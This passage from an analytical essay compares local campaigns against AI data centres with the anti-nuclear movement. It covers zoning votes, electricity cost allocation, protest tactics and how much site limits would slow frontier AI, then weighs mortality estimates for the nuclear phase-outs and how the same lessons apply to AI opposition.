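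This helps AI campaigners find allies, much as the campaign against advance charges for Seabrook drew in people who wanted the reactor. It also means a developer can win some of those allies over by paying for its own power supply, using less water or choosing a site far from houses. Some of the successful measures suggest that voters would accept a data centre on the right terms. Perry, Ohio, for example, now requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

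Campaigners against advanced AI would gain little from such a bargain, because a developer that met every local demand could still open the data centre and train the same models there. The campaigners may therefore have to choose between seeking the terms their neighbours want and seeking a ban the neighbours no longer support.

### Who pays for the electricity

Public utility commissions still have some power over AI companies through the electricity that data centres buy. A utility that serves a new data centre may have to build power stations and transmission lines, and the commission decides how to divide the cost among the utility's customers.

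Suppose the utility spends $3 billion on new equipment. With a 10 per cent return and depreciation over 30 years, it would collect $400 million for it in the first year. If the commission charged all of that to the data centres, other customers would pay nothing extra. If it spread the cost over all electricity sales and data centres bought a quarter of the electricity, the other customers would pay $300 million, or $150 each if there were two million of them. If the data centres then closed early, those customers might have to pay the remaining cost of the equipment, much as customers in the 1980s paid for abandoned reactors.

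In Georgia this has already changed who controls the commission. Democrats won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when data centres' effect on bills was a major issue. In November 2026 they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock. The new majority could make data centres pay more of the cost of serving them, or require long contracts so that other customers aren't left with the bill.

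Higher prices alone would probably not stop an AI company. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $70 million of electricity a year. If the building and its chips cost $4 billion and wore out evenly over eight years, they would cost $500 million a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the combined annual cost by about 12 per cent. A long wait for a grid connection would do much more harm, because the data centre could not run without power. The local utility usually wants the new customer, since the equipment it builds enlarges its rate base. Campaigners and ratepayers who oppose a data centre may therefore find the utility on the developer's side, much as those in the 1970s were often fighting the utility that wanted the reactor.

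### Offices and building sites

Protesters have gone to AI companies' offices more often than to data-centre construction sites, probably because the offices have well-known names on them and are in cities where campaigners live. Occupying an office can embarrass a company and reach its staff, some of whom may sympathise. But it would not stop much work, because employees can do their jobs elsewhere and the models run in data centres that may be hundreds of miles away. Brokers similarly phoned in their orders during the 1979 protest on Wall Street. Occupying a construction site could delay a project more, because the building work can only be done there. If a developer had borrowed $2 billion for a data centre at 8 per cent, each day's delay would cost about $440,000 in interest. But the occupiers would have to hold the site, which the Clamshell Alliance never managed to do at Seabrook.

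### Whether fewer sites would slow frontier AI

MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that restrictions on data centres could substantially reduce AI capacity. The most obvious reason to doubt this is that companies can build elsewhere. PSNH had to supply its own territory and could not move a half-built reactor to a friendlier state. A company training a model needs power, chips and a fast connection, but it can do the training far from its users. Even chips that a developer has already bought can go into another building.

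If a company asked ten towns at once, each decided independently, and each had an even chance of refusing, at least one would almost certainly agree. If each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the company would still find a willing town about 65 per cent of the time. A statewide moratorium would remove many sites at once, so one in Georgia or Texas could slow construction more than refusals by dozens of small towns.

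American companies can also build abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, ten times the size of the example above. But foreign sites have their own problems. For example, companies need American permission to export the best chips. A data centre abroad would be out of reach of local opponents in the United States, and the host country might allow less protest.

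A deeper objection is that AI companies may not need many more data centres to improve their models. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train each of most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

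A total of 10²⁶ operations is smaller than it looks. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed. About 25,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in four months and would use very roughly 35 megawatts, including cooling. Ohio's 25-megawatt limits would block a new data centre of that size, but a company could use an existing one.

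"Most" allows for exceptions, though. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Besides training the final model, companies need computing power so that researchers can test their ideas. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

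Suppose a company's computing power triples every year and its algorithms become six times as efficient, giving it 18 times as much effective computing power after a year. If local opposition stopped all growth in its computing power but did not affect its algorithms, the company would need about 19 months instead of 12 to reach the same point. Its progress would slow by more than a third.

The real slowdown could be larger, because fewer experiments would probably mean slower progress on algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research:

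*software progress ∝ L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵*

In this model, halving a company's research computing power slows its software progress by about 27 per cent. The company could make up the loss with 76 per cent more research labour. AI might supply some of that labour, but it would also use computing power.

The exponents are assumptions, so these percentages are only illustrations. Tadepalli was responding to an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the true share was under half once one counts the extra computing power Anthropic would have bought to make use of its faster researchers.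 If so, limits on computing power would restrain the company more than METR's figure implies.

Some new algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that could not expand would miss some of those gains. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small over the few months between companies' measurements of their progress. A shortage of sites that lasted for years might matter more.

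None of this would happen quickly. A town that refuses a data centre today blocks one that might have opened in a year or more, but does not affect those already running. A shortage of data centres might affect the companies' finances before their research, because they use the same computing power to serve paying customers. A company short of data-centre space would have to choose between selling its current models and developing the next ones. The more it depended on revenue growth to attract investors, the harder it would be to give up sales.

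## What the campaigns' success cost, and whether it should be copied

Even if campaigners could slow AI companies, they would have to ask whether this would benefit the public. People cite the fight over nuclear power to show that a society can restrain a technology, to learn how to do it, and to warn against trying. Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts can be used in all three ways. He concludes that technological development is not inevitable, and that small groups can block single projects and build national movements on those successes. But he estimates that the United States loses thousands of lives a year because it has made new reactors too expensive.

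If the movement stopped most of the missing reactors, it showed that campaigners can defeat a powerful industry, but it also shares the blame for the pollution from whatever replaced them. The figures for orders suggest that falling demand and high interest rates stopped most of the reactors, in which case campaigners deserve less credit and less blame.

### What the missing reactors would have replaced

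Heninger supposed that new reactors supplied a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, in place of coal or gas. He used death rates of about 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Air pollution causes most of the deaths from coal and gas. The rates were compiled by Our World in Data, a research website, and its *Nuclear Energy* warns that those for fossil fuels are probably too low because they come from European power stations with good pollution controls.

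Heninger also assumed that reactors could be much cheaper. He started from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, within the range estimated by the investment bank Lazard, and attributed $120 of it to construction. If American companies could build at South Korean prices, a quarter of their own, the cost would be:

*$30 + ($120 ÷ 4) = $60*

The last row of the table drops this assumption. It compares reactors at $150 with the middle of Lazard's ranges for coal and gas.

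| Effect each year | Reactors replace coal | Reactors replace gas |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | About 20,000 | About 2,000 |
| Climate damage avoided | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of electricity with cheap reactors | $16 billion lower | About the same |
| Cost of electricity with reactors at $150 | About $30 billion higher | About $73 billion higher |

Reactors that replaced coal would be worth building even at $150. Reactors that replaced gas might not be, because even after subtracting the climate benefit, the country would pay more than $20 million for each death avoided. Reactors as cheap as Heninger's would avoid this problem, but lighter regulation alone would probably not have made them that cheap, since redesigns and poor management also raised costs. The Kleinman Center's *Nuclear Energy Meets Climate Change* names competition from cheap shale gas as another reason the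 industry stagnated.

A reactor that opened in the 1980s would probably have saved more lives in its early years than it would now, because American electricity generation has shifted from coal to gas. Between 2010 and 2022 coal's share fell from 45 to 20 per cent, while gas rose from 24 to 40 per cent. Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, modelled which power stations would run more if every American reactor closed. The extra pollution would cause 5,200 deaths in a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. Existing reactors supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, so this result is comparable with Heninger's figures and falls between those for gas and coal.

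Direct evidence also comes from the 1980s, when the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down reactors after the Three Mile Island accident and coal plants made up the shortfall. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) examines the effects. Babies born near the coal plant that increased its output most weighed about 5 per cent less, while birth weights near plants with unchanged output did not differ, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

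Heninger's death rates also give a rough estimate of the deaths from closing Shoreham. A reactor of its size, about 800 megawatts, would produce around 5 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 70 per cent of the time. Replacing that electricity with gas would cause about 15 deaths a year, and replacing it with coal would cause about 125.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed working reactors, so the cost of its phase-out can be estimated without guessing what the reactors would have cost to build. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing about half the country's nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, had a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think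 the phase-out worthwhile.

*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) explains the method. The economists used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a model that predicted each power station's hourly output with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, and AI Impacts' figure of 1,100 extra German deaths a year appears to come from that version.

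*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for two pro-nuclear groups, estimates that the phase-out had caused 24,000 deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year. It assumes that the reactors would have kept producing as much as in 2010, and that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost output until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced more of that output, so the coal share may be too high.

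### The largest estimates

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates that the world has lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because countries built fewer nuclear plants after Chernobyl. The paper finds that growth slowed by 0.301 plants per country per year, which over 34 countries and 38 years comes to 389 missing plants. It then uses satellite measurements of pollution near existing plants to estimate that each missing plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life.

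Makarin and colleagues warn that the total "should not be interpreted literally" and could not put a value on the meltdowns avoided. The American share, 173 plants and 141 million years of life, is especially doubtful because US utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, eight years before Chernobyl.

Their evidence on the fossil-fuel industry is more useful to campaigners. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies contributed more to members of Congress, and their contributions became associated with more votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against it. People who oppose a technology because it is dangerous can therefore end up helping a competitor that does more harm.

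Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blamed the Three Mile Island accident for about 200 unbuilt American reactors and 2.3 million deaths. They compared the United States with a weighted average of countries that kept building, leaving out several that had also slowed down. The reactors working in 1979 reflected orders from years earlier, so the estimate of the accident's effect also includes the effect of the collapse in orders in 1974 and 1975. The death toll depends on new reactors reaching about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, more than three times the size of the reactors that companies were building.

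### The opponents' answer

Opponents of nuclear power say these calculations leave out much of what the campaigns prevented, above all accidents. Makarin and colleagues cite two rates of serious core damage for older reactors, once per 100,000 years of operation and once per 20,000. If 200 more reactors had each run for 40 years, these rates would imply between 0.08 and 0.4 accidents in total.

Energy Skeptic's *Nuclear power is not the solution* puts the cost of Fukushima at about a tenth of Japan's GDP in 2019, which would be roughly $500 billion. If every core accident were that expensive, the higher accident rate would imply an expected cost of $200 billion, or $5 billion a year. If the accident rates are right, that is much less than the benefit of replacing coal with so many reactors. Opponents have a stronger complaint about who would pay, because American law caps reactor owners'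 liability and could leave the public to cover much of the cost.

Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept older reactors running past their planned retirement dates and that older reactors have more accidents, so building fewer new reactors did not simply reduce the number of accidents.

The history magazine Origins emphasises that reactors also leave radioactive waste and are expensive to dismantle. These problems are real but hard to compare with deaths from coal, because much of the waste will outlast the institutions responsible for it. Some campaigners believe that reactors kill people even when they operate normally. *Clamshell Alliance returns to the barricades* (Detmold, 2026) reports that a doctor at a protest in September 2026 cited Harvard research linking 115,000 cancer deaths since 2000 to living near American reactors. If reactors had caused those deaths, the toll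 would cancel out much of the benefit of cleaner air. But the finding is a correlation, and people near reactors may differ from others in ways that affect cancer rates.

The opponents' best economic argument is that coal was not the only alternative to nuclear power. Interveners at Midland had said that saving electricity might make the plant unnecessary, and demand did grow much more slowly than utilities expected. Renewables now also compete with nuclear power on price. Lazard put new onshore wind at $26 to $54 per megawatt-hour and large solar farms at $29 to $42, against at least $129 for nuclear. Gawel and Strunz argue in *Why Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* that Germany could eventually do without both nuclear power and fossil fuels. But cheap wind and solar power did not exist in the 1980s, and even in the 2010s Germany could have used its new renewables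 to close coal plants before nuclear ones.

### The warning to opponents of AI

In 2026 supporters of AI used this history against AI's opponents. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The axis of US decline*, complains that the same activists now oppose AI, data centres and nuclear power. He imagines a United States that had carried out a 1960s plan for a thousand reactors by 2000. At 1,000 megawatts each, running 90 per cent of the time, those reactors would produce almost twice as much electricity as the country uses today, and utilities would have struggled to find customers for it.

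The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* argues that the United States gave up its lead in nuclear energy to China and could do the same with AI. *The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (Flanakin, 2026) accuses opponents of using a "fear-driven playbook", but concedes that many people are right to be angry about water and electricity bills. Both articles say little about the fall in demand that led utilities to cancel so many reactors. Still, the warning holds even if campaigners caused only part of the decline, as long as they stopped some reactors that would have done more good than harm.

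Geoffrey Miller, who broadly supports nuclear power, answered the warning differently in a comment on Harrison's study of protest movements. Miller thought people could learn effective strategies even from movements with misguided goals. Harrison agreed that studying only admirable movements would discard useful evidence. But he acknowledged the broader question of whether such a mixed set of examples should make people worry about poor reasoning among AI activists. He replied that he had chosen the movements because they faced similar commercial and geopolitical pressures, not because they reasoned alike.

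Miller is right that a tactic can work for a bad cause, but some tactics do more damage than others when the people using them are mistaken. The Byron hearings held up a reactor only until its owner produced the missing evidence. Suffolk County's refusal could have delayed Shoreham for just as many years even if the county's evacuation estimates had been wrong. Campaigners who are unsure of their judgement therefore have a reason to ask for hearings that would test the evidence on AI models.

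### Whether the opponents misjudged the risk

Opponents of reactors had good reason to distrust official estimates. In 1975 a federal study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. Yet the accident exposed nearby residents to an average of only 1.7 millirem of radiation, less than people receive from natural sources in two days.

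Many opponents made a larger mistake by comparing a reactor with no power station, rather than with the coal plant that would run in its place. Deschenes notes that a nuclear accident is easy to see, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. This criticism of opponents is partly hindsight, since researchers now know more about air pollution than campaigners did in the 1970s.

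People who want to stop AI could make a similar mistake. They can describe a catastrophe vividly, but nobody can name the patients who would die because a medical discovery came later. They also have no record of AI disasters to calculate the risk from. If fear of AI proved exaggerated, a long halt could do enormous harm that would largely go unseen.

But the lack of a record is also a reason for caution. Engineers in the 1970s could inspect working reactors and measure how often pumps and valves failed, whereas nobody can test a superintelligent system before someone builds it. Several leaders of AI companies have called for slower development, so the fear is harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. The possible harm is also much greater than with reactors. A halt that led to a million deaths would still be expected to save more lives than it took if it reduced the chance of everyone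 dying by more than 1 in 8,000.

That calculation works only if the halt reduces the risk, and a rival that finished the same system a few months later could remove most of the benefit. People who can choose the probability can also use the calculation to justify stopping almost anything. The nuclear case therefore gives AI's opponents a reason to estimate the losses a halt would cause as carefully as the harm it might prevent, though it does not show that they are wrong.

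Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chernobyl destroyed nuclear power's legitimacy in Italy, which voted against it in 1987 and closed its last reactor by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, a few months after Fukushima. Developers and others who expect great benefits from AI therefore have their own reason to prevent a disaster, even one in another country.

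### AI and the nuclear revival

AI companies have become some of the nuclear industry's most important customers. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12 per cent by 2028, according to a forecast that Pethokoukis cites. Constellation Energy is restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft. Meta has agreed a 1.2-gigawatt deal with the reactor company Oklo, Google has signed with Kairos Power, and Amazon has invested more than $300 million in X-energy. In March 2026 another developer, TerraPower, received a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming.

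The revival has brought some of the original protesters back. On 30 September 2026 about three dozen people, including veterans of the campaign against Seabrook, gathered outside a conference on new reactors in Lowell, Massachusetts. Detmold reports that the organisers had invited the governors of six north-eastern states, but none came.

Opponents of AI don't have to oppose the reactors as well. A data centre that used one gigawatt all year would consume about 8.8 terawatt-hours. At Heninger's death rates, generating that electricity would cause about 220 deaths a year with coal, about 26 with gas, and fewer than one with nuclear power. Blocking the data centre would prevent those deaths only if the company did not build it somewhere else.
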